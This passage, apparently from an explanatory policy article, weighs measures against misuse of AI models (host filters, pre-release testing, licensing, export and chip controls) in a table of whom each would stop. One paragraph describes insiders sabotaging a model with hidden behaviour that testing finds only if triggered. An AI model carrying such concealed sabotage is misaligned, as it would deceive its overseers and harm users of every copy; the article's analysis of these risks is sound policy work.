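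Filters on every host would also obstruct people like Hugging Face's investigators. Hosts could exempt security teams whose identity they had checked, and anyone with suitable hardware could still run the model privately. Wealthy criminals could do the same, but the filters would still stop the many people who don't have £220,000 for the hardware. They would not prevent misuse of smaller models, which run on ordinary computers.

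### Which builders each measure would stop

The measures differ in which malicious people they affect. The judgments in this table assume that officials enforce each measure competently.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Whom it could stop | Who would get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary in the US, with open-weight models exempt | Someone who would have altered a new model, if its developer withholds it after a bad result | Anyone who can use an older or foreign model |
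| Licensing | None in the US | The same person, even if the developer wanted to publish | Anyone who can use a model from a country without licences |
| Export controls on closed models | One order, in June | A foreign customer seeking help from the model | An American, or anyone who turns to an open model |
| Chip controls | In force and recently extended | A foreign state or company training a harmful model from scratch | Anyone altering a finished model |
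| Duties on hosts | Proposed | A customer who can't afford the hardware for a large model | Anyone who runs the model privately |

No measure in the table would reliably stop an insider. Testing before release might reveal that a model had been sabotaged, but only if the testers happened to trigger the hidden behaviour. Publishing the weights would let more people look for that behaviour, but everyone who downloaded the model before the sabotage was discovered would have a sabotaged copy.

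Withholding weights also would not stop a government from building a harmful AI for itself. Amodei considers this the greater danger, and thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Chip controls might delay China, but they would not protect against a government that has plenty of chips, including the American one. A rule about which models a company may publish would not even reveal such a project, because nobody intends to publish the model.
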